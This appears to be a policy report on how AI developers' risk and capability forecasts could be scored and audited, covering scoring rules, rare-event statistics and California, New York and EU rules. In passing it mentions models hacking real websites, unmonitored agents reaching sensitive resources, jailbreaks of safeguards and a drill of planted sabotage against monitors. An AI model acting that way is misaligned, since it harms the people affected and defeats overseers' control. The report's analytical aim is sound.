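A developer could also make poor predictions look good by choosing the error measure afterwards. Gneiting simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price by three forecasters. A statistician knew how the price behaved and forecast its true average for each day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had by far the smallest squared errors, but the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error, and the optimist won when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast. A developer should therefore name the measure when it makes the prediction.

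Vague wording can let a developer grade its own predictions too kindly. OpenAI wrote that its models were not "able to sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, although one model, Deep Research, solved 70% of the challenges. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient. The standard in Anthropic's safety policy is often a similarly vague "strong argument" that a risk is under control. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic presumably decides whether its own argument is strong.

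When a company makes a prediction, it can check the wording by inventing a few possible outcomes and asking two people outside the team to grade the prediction against each one. If they disagree, the company should rewrite the prediction before it has a stake in the answer.

A developer may redefine the target of its prediction. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman considers the new method more realistic, because users can often try several times and pick the best result. But improving a test can reverse the conclusion about a forecast. If the company had forecast 0.40, the forecast would have been 0.25 too high by the first method and 0.32 too low by the second.

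A developer can also change the standard for judging a prediction by dropping a caveat. In its evaluation of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said one biology test had become too easy for it to rule out dangerous ability. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic later reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the test's threshold, without repeating this warning.

A developer that improves its definition should publish the result under both the old and new definitions. METR (2026) did something similar when it expected Anthropic to revise its February Risk Report. It published one review of the existing text and another that allowed for the expected changes, with an appendix explaining how the two differed.

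A developer may blame a bad forecast on having used more computing power than planned. That can be a fair defence, but staff are more likely to look for such explanations after a miss than after a success. Suppose a developer forecasts a score of 70% for one model and 84% for another, then gives both twice the planned computing power, and they score 78% and 83%. If rerunning the old method with the actual computing power raises both forecasts by 5 points, the first model's score goes from 8 points above its forecast to 3 above, while the second's goes from 1 point below to 6 below.

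The second forecast had looked nearly perfect only because extra computing power made up for most of the staff's overestimate. The company should therefore save its forecasting method along with its assumptions, rerun successful forecasts as well as failed ones, and publish the error before and after the correction.

A developer might hide a missed goal by replacing it with a new one. Anthropic's online archive, *Previous goals*, preserves the original wording and target dates of safety goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". All full-time employees also receive an unredacted copy of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and many of them would notice if a goal disappeared.

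These are good safeguards, but the company itself judges why it changed a goal. Some changes are sensible, for example when a better protection makes an old one unnecessary. Under a stricter rule, the company could adopt a new goal at any time but would still have to grade the old one on its original date, and it could explain any miss alongside the grade.

### Would compulsory grading make companies predict less?

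The main objection to compulsory grading is that it could punish the companies that say the most. A company could protect itself by making fewer predictions, using vaguer language or forecasting only what it already knows. Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory partly supports this objection: in it, concern for reputation makes forecasters less informative even when nobody intends to deceive.

A developer might retreat from firm statements, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 policy, although it did not give grading as the reason. The company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, considered the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake and preferred aspirational goals, according to Mowshowitz. Karnofsky also thinks Risk Reports are more likely to be honest and complete because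 no finding in them automatically blocks a model's release. Mowshowitz criticizes most of the policy but agrees on this point.

The same reasoning suggests that regulators should not penalize each wrong forecast. If a high forecast of danger stopped a release and a wrong one brought a fine, a company would have two reasons to understate the danger it expected. Publishing the grade already puts some pressure on the company.

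A more direct remedy is to require every developer to predict the same quantities. An outside body could choose ten, such as the next model's score on a sealed hacking test or the number of successful attacks on its safeguards within six months. Developers would give a median and upper and lower quartiles for each by the same date. A company could not then avoid a difficult subject or reply that something "could" happen, and a missing answer would be obvious.

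Fixed questions can become obsolete when models master a test, and they may differ from the predictions a company uses to plan its work. A company might also submit bland official forecasts while relying on franker private ones. An auditor could look for this by comparing the official forecasts with internal plans, and might find that a company that publicly expected slow progress had already scheduled safeguards for a much stronger model.

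Uninformative forecasts can also pass a weak test. Marinovic and colleagues point out that a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as each day's forecast will be well calibrated without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather. The outside body should therefore choose questions that a developer's private knowledge ought to help answer.

The benefits of the fixed set seem to outweigh these drawbacks. Developers have published so few gradable predictions that compulsory grading could not deprive the public of much. It would be more serious if a company's staff stopped writing down candid forecasts for fear that outsiders would later read them. Limiting the duty to the fixed set would reduce that fear, because exploratory forecasts could stay private. Companies could still be selective about which of their other predictions they publicize, so a company that advertises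 a private success should have to publish the whole series it belongs to.

### What insiders do better

Self-assessment has advantages. Fabo and colleagues stress that central banks know more about their policies than outsiders do and care intensely about their reputation. They do not conclude that readers should discount central bank research. AI developers have an even larger information advantage over outsiders. Their staff can see failed training runs, unreleased models, discarded tests and the assumptions behind a forecast, most of which never become public.

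Insiders can also discover mistakes that an outsider would not know to look for, such as the eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's safeguards. ai.rud.is calls the resulting change to an earlier risk rating "a quiet retroactive downgrade". That is fair criticism of the presentation, but the company did disclose the fault. Mowshowitz discusses other awkward disclosures in the same report, including training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored agents having access to sensitive resources.

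The people who made a forecast learn the most from grading it. An outsider may find that a forecast was 10 points too low, but the staff can remember that they distrusted a promising trial run or assumed a new training method would fail. They are also the ones who can change how the next forecast is made.

Hiding forecasters' names inside a company may help. Economists have used anonymous surveys since 1946 because they believe people forecast more honestly when nobody can connect them with their errors. Staff who feared for their careers could anonymously disagree with an executive's public prediction, and the company could later publish their median forecast beside the official one and grade both.

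## How can predictions be scored, including predictions of harm that never happens?

Even if every developer answered the same questions, someone would have to grade the answers, and a bad grading rule rewards forecasters for saying things they don't believe. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) described how weather forecasters could hedge by "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out what a grading rule rewards than what the weather will do. The scoring rule Brier proposed to prevent this is still a standard way to grade yes-or-no predictions.

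### Yes-or-no predictions

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

BS = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n.

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

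Suppose that a developer's staff believe an event has probability q but state the probability p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

They can't change the last term, which depends only on how uncertain the event is, but they can reduce (p − q)² to zero by stating the probability they believe. For an event they believe is 70% likely, their expected score is 0.21 if they say 70%, 0.25 if they say 50% or 90%, and 0.30 if they say 100%.

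Squaring the gaps is essential because averaging the unsquared gaps would reward the staff for claiming certainty. The same staff could then expect a score of 0.42 by saying 70% and a better score, 0.30, by saying 100%.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score. Under such a rule, developers can't expect to improve their scores by lying, but they may still have reason to misstate their forecasts to influence investors or regulators.

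### Did the forecaster beat a simple rival?

A Brier score of 0.10 is excellent for events that happen half the time and terrible for events that happen 2% of the time, because someone who always said 2% would score about 0.02. The auditor therefore needs a baseline forecast for the same events. A skill score expresses the comparison as

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score).

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasts as good as the baseline have a skill of 0, and worse ones have a negative skill. In Brier's example, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.095 on today's scale (the original formula doubles every score). It rained three times, so saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21. Against that baseline, the forecaster's skill was 1 − 0.095/0.21, or 0.55.

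Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. The distortion can be large for a single forecast. Suppose the baseline forecast is 20% and the staff believe the probability is 50%. The baseline scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so dividing by the baseline's score makes errors count 16 times as much when the event doesn't happen. The staff would maximise their expected skill score by forecasting about 6%.

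This advantage fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, but a developer may have only a few. The auditor can avoid the problem by grading on the baseline's score minus the developer's, because the developer's forecasts don't affect the baseline's score. The auditor can then report the skill score beside that difference for readers' convenience.

### Quantities

For quantities such as a test score, the auditor can report the forecast error and the share of results that fall inside the developer's stated ranges. If the developer gives each range an 80% chance of containing the result, about eight in ten results should fall inside. But a developer could achieve this by giving very wide ranges for eight out of ten forecasts and very narrow ones for the other two.

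Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, which penalises width as well as misses. In a version where lower is better, it is

(upper end − lower end) + (2/α) × distance by which the outturn missed the range,

where α is the probability the forecaster left outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each point of a miss costs as much as ten points of width. In one of their simulations, three methods produced ranges that each contained about 95% of 100,000 outturns. The method with the narrowest ranges on average scored 10.64, worse than the 9.55 of a slightly wider one, because it was narrow at the wrong times.

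*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast that an auditor could score this way. In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's time horizon for the best model at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, Cotra considered this much too low and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours. If it turned out to be 100, the January range of 15 to 40 hours would score 25 + 5 × 60 = 325, while a range of 10 to 150 hours would score 140.

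### An invented audit

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a developer gives an auditor six predictions. On the same day, a control group that knows only public facts answers the same questions, which provides the baseline. Four of the predictions concern yes-or-no events in 2027:

| Event | Developer | Baseline | Happened? | Developer's squared gap | Baseline's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
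| A model completes 20 of 40 sealed network-intrusion tasks by 30 June | 60% | 40% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| An outsider reports a jailbreak that gets answers to half the biological-weapons questions | 10% | 30% | Yes | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Monitors miss over 5% of the sabotage attempts planted in a December drill | 20% | 30% | No | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| A model matches the company's engineers on a debugging test | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
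| Total | | | | 1.05 | 1.10 |

The developer's Brier score is 1.05/4, or 0.26, and its skill is 1 − 1.05/1.10, or about 0.05, so it barely beat people who had never seen its models. One event out of the four made its skill mediocre instead of excellent. If nobody had found the jailbreak, the developer's total would have been 0.25 and the outsiders' total 0.70, giving a skill of 0.64.

The other two predictions are 80% ranges:

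| Quantity | Developer's range | Baseline's range | Outturn | Developer's interval score | Baseline's interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss of the spring model | 1.50 to 1.54 | 1.48 to 1.60 | 1.53 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Programming score of the autumn model | 64% to 76% | 58% to 82% | 78% | 32 | 24 |

The developer did well on loss, where its range was a third as wide as the baseline's and still contained the actual result. On the programming test, its median of 70% was closer to the actual result than the baseline's 68%, but it scored worse because its range was too narrow.

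The auditor then has to explain the errors. Company records might show that staff had tested only single messages, while the successful jailbreak took several conversations. If an engineer had pointed out this gap in November 2026, the 10% forecast was inefficient as well as unlucky, because it left out information the company already had. The programming forecast needs a different explanation, because the company trained the autumn model with twice the computing power it had assumed.

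### Separating a changed assumption from a bad method

The developer saved its forecasting method in January, so the auditor can rerun it with the actual computing power. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 0.25 to the natural logarithm of the odds of success under this method. A 70% chance of success means odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85. Adding 0.25 gives 1.10, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

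With the right assumption, the developer would have forecast 75%. The changed assumption accounts for 5 points of the 8-point error, and the method accounts for the other 3. The same correction moves the developer's range to about 70% to 80%, which contains the actual result and has an interval score of about 11.

The baseline needs the same correction, or the developer's forecast would benefit from information that the baseline lacked. The baseline's range becomes about 64% to 85%, and its score becomes about 22. The developer's skill on this question rises from −0.33 to about 0.5. The developer's method was sound, but its public forecast would still have misled anyone who used it to prepare for the autumn model.

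When a rerun corrects several assumptions, the effect attributed to each one can depend on the order in which the auditor corrects them. Suppose that extra computing power alone would have added 5 points, better data alone 4 points, and both together 8.5. Computing power then accounts for 5 points if the auditor corrects it first and 4.5 if the auditor corrects it second. The combined correction is 8.5 points in either order, so it is the figure to rely on.

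Chan raises the possibility of asking for separate predictions for different amounts of computing power. If the developer had filed 70% for the planned amount and 75% for double, nobody would need to trust a rerun made after the result was known. However, a forecast lapses if its condition never occurs, so a company could erase a forecast by dropping a run that was going badly. The auditor should publish the number of lapsed forecasts and the reason for each.

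### What a few quiet years can show

The methods above need outcomes, and a forecast of catastrophe may not have an outcome for decades. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its models will cause a catastrophe, and five years pass without one.

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of seeing no event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the largest value that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no event. It is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation, called the rule of three, is poor for small n, for which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

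| Trials without an event | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no use | 95% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Five years without the harm are therefore compatible with an annual risk of up to 45%. Supporting the company's claim from the record alone would take about 3,000 such years. Five harm-free years would occur 99.5% of the time if the annual risk were 1 in 1,000 and 59% of the time if it were 1 in 10, so they favour the lower figure only slightly, by less than two to one.

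Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help. After a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate is three catastrophes per billion. If the company expects another billion conversations next year, it still can't rule out a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe. Pooling ten developers' records over five years would give 50 company-years, but the developers use similar methods and face the same attackers, so their records are not independent.

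Doctors have the same problem when no harm has been reported from a new drug. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The same questions apply to AI. Until Anthropic searched its old records and discovered that its models had hacked real websites, its count of such events would have been zero.

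Small samples can rule out large risks. Carter and Woolson consider a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at one dose. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Similarly, a few years without a catastrophe could refute a prediction that most years would have one.

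The Brier score is not much help with rare events either. In a year without a catastrophe, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% receive Brier scores that differ by less than 0.0001. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. After a catastrophe, it would be 6.9 for the 0.1% forecast and 4.6 for the 1% forecast. That difference is large, but it would come too late to be useful.

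### Grading only after a disaster

People tend to examine forecasts after something terrible has happened. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show that this rewards anyone who always predicts disaster. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over all the outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the ideal forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the ideal forecaster.

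Forecasters can face serious consequences after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If an AI model causes a disaster, investigators should grade every forecast the developer made about comparable models, including its warnings about models that did no harm.

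### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning that prevents harm can look the same as a false alarm. Suppose staff predict a 40% chance that, within a year, someone will carry out a serious attack with the help of the company's model unless the company adds new filters. The company adds them, and no attack happens. The probability of that outcome was 96% if the warning was right and the filters cut the chance of an attack to 4%, and 100% if the model could never have helped an attacker. These probabilities are so close that a year without an attack is only weak evidence about whether the warning was right. The evidence gets weaker as safeguards improve, because the two probabilities get closer.

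The staff should therefore file two forecasts, 40% without the filters and 4% with them. The auditor can grade only the 4% forecast against events, and only weakly. To check the 40% forecast, testers could use a copy of the model without the filters to attempt the attack on a mock target in a sealed environment. Records of blocked requests would also help. Several well-planned attempts would show that the danger was real, while a year without any suspicious requests would make the warning look exaggerated.

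Without such checks, a team could raise alarms with no risk to its record, because any forecast that led to a precaution would go unscored. But the company would pay for the precautions, so its managers have a reason to check.

### What an auditor can grade instead

A claim of catastrophic risk depends on smaller claims, many of which can be tested within a year. A developer can cheat on each of these smaller claims in a different way.

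Predictions about **test results** are the quickest to grade, but a company that predicts a low score can get one by not trying hard. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of software memory flaws. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several attempts. The prediction should therefore specify the tools and number of attempts, and outsiders who want a high score should run the test.

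Even an honestly run test may not give much warning. Developers hope to see a milder skill before the dangerous one it leads to, but both could appear at once. A company that correctly predicts the milder skill has not shown that it would predict the dangerous one.

The rule of three works far better for safeguard failure rates than for catastrophes, because testers can attack a safeguard thousands of times. If 3,000 independent attacks all fail, the safeguard's failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But the company might choose weak attacks or count 3,000 variations on one idea as separate trials, so outsiders should design the attacks and earn more for those that succeed. The prediction should also state how many attempts an attacker is expected to make, since a filter that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent attempts.

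A developer can meet its forecast of incident counts by looking for incidents less carefully. The auditor can estimate what share of incidents the developer finds by planting fake ones. If staff find 30 of 50 planted incidents, they probably catch about 60% of real ones, so if they report 12, there were probably about 20 in total. This works only if the fakes are about as hard to find as the real ones. The developer must also define an incident in advance, or it could split or merge cases to reach the number it predicted.

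A developer that forecasts when it will reach a capability threshold can postpone the test or reinterpret the wording. To limit this, it could file probabilities for several dates, such as 20% by June, 50% by December and 75% by the following June, and let an outside panel apply the original wording. The panel should also be able to order the test. Because the three probabilities depend on a single event, the auditor should count them as one prediction when working out how much evidence there is.

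The auditor can also grade the reasoning behind a prediction. Lerch and colleagues open their paper with a 1607 epigram about how people judge a plan by its result. They think a foolish planner wise if his plan ends well, and call even Cato a fool if his prudent plan ends badly. METR avoided this mistake in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, where it agreed with the rating but criticised the argument for it.

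To limit hindsight bias, reviewers could judge whether a developer's conclusion followed from its original reasoning and the evidence it had at the time, without learning what happened. A developer might respond by listing every possible consideration, so that it could later point to whichever proved right. Requiring it to name the three or four assumptions that matter most, with a probability for each, would make that harder. Reviewers may still disagree, so two groups should work separately and publish any differences.

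### When the test changes or the outcome is disputed

Cotra's forecast shows that a test can stop giving precise measurements before a forecast comes due. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval contains Cotra's entire range. Only 19 of METR's tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If a test can't measure beyond a certain level, the auditor should record the result as "at least" that level and grade only the predictions this settles.

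METR also changed its set of tasks during the year. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An auditor can connect an old test to a new one by running both on the same models. METR (2026) did this for an earlier revision in January, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. But it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. Developers should therefore keep old models available until forecasts about them are resolved.

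Such changes affect some forecasts less than others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An auditor can therefore grade a forecast of the doubling time with more confidence than a forecast of a 24-hour time horizon.

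A time-horizon forecast that is too low by a factor of ten could also be a small misjudgement in one part of the scale and a large one in another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

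Other outcomes depend on human judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A developer that predicted success on such a task would need to name the judges beforehand. Disputes will still happen. For example, Cotra concluded in November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for automated research, while the company had said only that it might do so soon.

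In a small audit, one disputed result can reverse the verdict. Suppose the model in the invented audit completed its twentieth intrusion task only with a hint, and the panel ruled that this did not count. The developer's total would rise from 1.05 to 1.25, the baseline's would fall from 1.10 to 0.90, and the developer's skill would drop from 0.05 to −0.39. The auditor should publish both results and the reason for the ruling.

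### How many predictions are enough?

If a forecaster gives 20 independent events a 70% chance each, 14 should happen, but chance alone could produce as few as 10 or as many as 18. An auditor needs about 80 such events to estimate the true frequency to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 320 to estimate it to within 5 points. The auditor needs about 170 to have an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster whose "70%" events happen only 60% of the time.

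A consistent pattern can show up sooner. Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts into five groups:

| Stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

The groups averaged only 17 forecasts each, too few to judge any one group precisely. But in four of the five groups, it rained less often than even the group's lowest stated chance, so the forecasters probably overestimated the chance of rain.

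At six predictions a year, a developer would need more than 13 years to accumulate 80, even if it gave them all the same probability. Pooling predictions across companies would be faster, but the errors are correlated. For example, an unexpected acceleration in AI would make many forecasts too low at once. If the errors of 100 forecasts have an average correlation of just 0.1, their average is about as informative as the average of nine independent errors.

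A developer can collect results faster by predicting individual test tasks. For example, it might estimate a model's probability of success on each of 400 hacking tasks before running them, then usefully check its calibration within days. Even if those predictions score very well, the developer could still be badly wrong about the chance that someone will use the model to shut down a power grid.

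## Who should check the predictions, and what do present rules require?

An auditor can apply these scoring methods only to predictions that a developer has written down and handed over. California, New York and the EU have adopted detailed rules for frontier developers, but only the EU's code of practice calls for a forecast.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
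|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | No | No | Yes, of when a model will reach a higher risk tier |
| Risk assessments | Summary at each release, and normally every three months for internal use | Much the same | Full report to the regulator at release |
| Updates | Yearly review of the safety framework | Yearly review of the safety framework | Yearly review of the framework, and usually six-monthly reports on the most capable models |
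| Look back at earlier estimates | No | No | Only as one thing that may affect the safety margin |

### California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties, set out in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, apply to large frontier developers. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

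A developer can fulfil these duties without disclosing that a result surprised it. It could report in March that its models pose little risk and in June that the newest one poses a great deal, without having to explain the difference. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

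SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception protects an honest, careful forecast that proves wrong, but it might not protect a sincere forecast that ignored the company's own test results, because such a forecast may not have been reasonable.

New York also dropped an audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a yearly independent audit of each large developer's safety protocols, with a published summary. The amendment as introduced in January, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits this audit and copies most of the duties in California's law. The governor signed the final version on 27 March, and it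 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The New York law is still the more promising of the two for a retrospective audit. It puts a new office inside the state's financial regulator in charge, whereas the original act gave that job largely to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the January text, a levy on large developers funds the office, which may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could probably use that power to require audits of past predictions without a new law, although a developer might challenge this in court.

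Both states also give some legal force to promises that developers make voluntarily. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. If a company's framework promised to grade every risk forecast once a year, the company would have to do so or publicly justify changing the framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the promise out. Anthropic says it will use separate documents where the law exceeds or differs from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so its promise in that policy to grade its safety goals may not be legally enforceable.

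### The European request for a forecast

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask developers to sort each major risk into tiers defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

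The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. An estimate such as "a 20% chance by June 2027 and a 60% chance by December 2027" would give an auditor most of what they need. But the code also accepts a range such as "2027 to 2029" with no probability attached, and an auditor can't check calibration without knowing how likely the developer thinks that range is.

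Developers may also take into account estimates they produced together. Pooling could make the forecasts more accurate, but if five companies submit the same shared estimate, the auditor has only one forecast to grade.

A developer must keep its framework up to date and record how and why it has changed. The AI Office, which supervises these developers for the EU, receives the full framework and every update within five business days, so it could compare a company's successive estimates with the date a model actually reached the tier. The code does not require anyone to do this. In its yearly review, the developer considers whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework suits the models it expects over the next 12 months, but not whether last year's expectations were right.

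The code mentions past accuracy once, in its rules on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Developers must leave a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in their assessments, and the code gives "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what to consider. A developer can't consider historical accuracy without measuring it, so the AI Office has some basis for asking to see the measurements. But because it is only an example, a developer could reply that it based its margin on other weaknesses.

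Auditors can also grade the reports on individual models, because in each one the developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. If a company writes, for example, that its argument fails once a model can break into a defended network without help, an auditor has a clear test to apply later. The developer must also update the report if new developments suggest that its assessment was materially inaccurate.

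The public may see little of this. The AI Office gets the reports without redactions, except those required by national security law. Everyone else gets only a summary, and only to the extent that publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers can leave out sensitive commercial information, which could include their estimated dates.

The code is voluntary, and a company that does not sign it has to show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as both its framework under California law and its public summary for the EU.

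The signatories also meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. At the taskforce's July 2026 meeting, the office discussed how information on the real-world use of models could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The taskforce would be a sensible place to agree on forecasting questions that every company would answer in the same form.

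### How an honest audit could end up in court

Investors might sue a developer listed in the United States over its predictions, but the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies from some of these claims. Investors generally can't win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company identified it as one and warned of the important factors that could make it wrong. Even without proper warnings, investors have to prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false.

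Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, so it does not cover the forecasts in Anthropic's filings for its offering. It also does not cover statements of present fact, such as "our models have not crossed the threshold", and it does not prevent the Securities and Exchange Commission from bringing its own case.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives people who buy shares in a first offering an unusually strong claim if the registration documents were materially false or misleading, because they do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them or was even careless. A wrong forecast is not automatically a false statement, because the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion does not become untrue just because events refute it. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.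 For example, a developer might write "we believe our safeguards will be ready for our next models" after its safety team has warned in writing that they won't be. Omitting the warning could make the sentence misleading even if the executives sincerely disagreed with the team.

Courts also apply an older doctrine, "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings can protect the issuer of an optimistic forecast from liability. This doctrine does cover first offerings. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by people who had bought bonds to finance Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, because the prospectus had warned them in detail that the casino might not earn enough to pay its debts.

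A record of past errors would be a good source of such warnings. An investor would learn far more from "Our last six forecasts of this score were too low by 9 points on average" than from a general remark that forecasts may prove wrong.

The same sentence could help someone suing the company. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can generally quote a company's own statements against it. Rule 407 stops plaintiffs from using a developer's later improvements, such as a better forecasting method, as proof of fault. But many courts do not extend that protection to reports that analyse what went wrong, and a retrospective audit is such a report.

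Admitting a large error is less legally risky than it sounds, because the usual claim of securities fraud requires intent or recklessness, and judges have been wary of "fraud by hindsight" since an influential 1978 opinion by Judge Henry Friendly. A finding that a forecast was inefficient, meaning that it failed to use available information, is riskier for the company because a plaintiff will ask who had the information and ignored it. Lawyers might therefore let the company publish "our forecast was 20 points too low" but delete the explanation, which is the part others could learn from.

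Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation by barring lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a suit for damages, although lawyers can still investigate the same facts themselves. Legislators could protect the explanations in an audit in a similar way if the developer filed a complete audit on time. They should not extend the protection to the original statement, because a company that had lied in its prospectus could then escape liability by admitting the lie in a later audit.

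Audit results could also matter under consumer protection law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of that law. It wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can act against a deceptive claim without proving intent. An audit showing that safeguards had failed more often than forecast would hurt a company that kept advertising them, but help one that had promptly corrected its claims.

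### Four possible auditors

The auditor could be the developer itself, the developer with an outside reviewer, an independent evaluator working inside the company, or a public body.

| | Access | Independence | Funding | Skill | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | Everything | None | Company | Knows the models best | Company decides |
| Self-audit with outside review | Whatever the company puts in its report | Fair | Company or reviewer | Good | Reviewer can criticise the report but not reveal secrets |
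| Inside evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to show | Good, if the fee does not depend on the company | Fees, donations or a levy | Good, but few people have it | Depends on the contract |
| Public body | Whatever the law lets it demand | Independent of companies, less so of politicians | Taxes or a levy | Hard to recruit | Limited by confidentiality rules |

A self-audit is quick, and a company can make it more honest by letting many employees read it. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy approve it. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version, and staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. An employee who remembered an embarrassing forecast could ask why the report left it out. But employees often own shares in the company, and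 outsiders would not know how the company answered.

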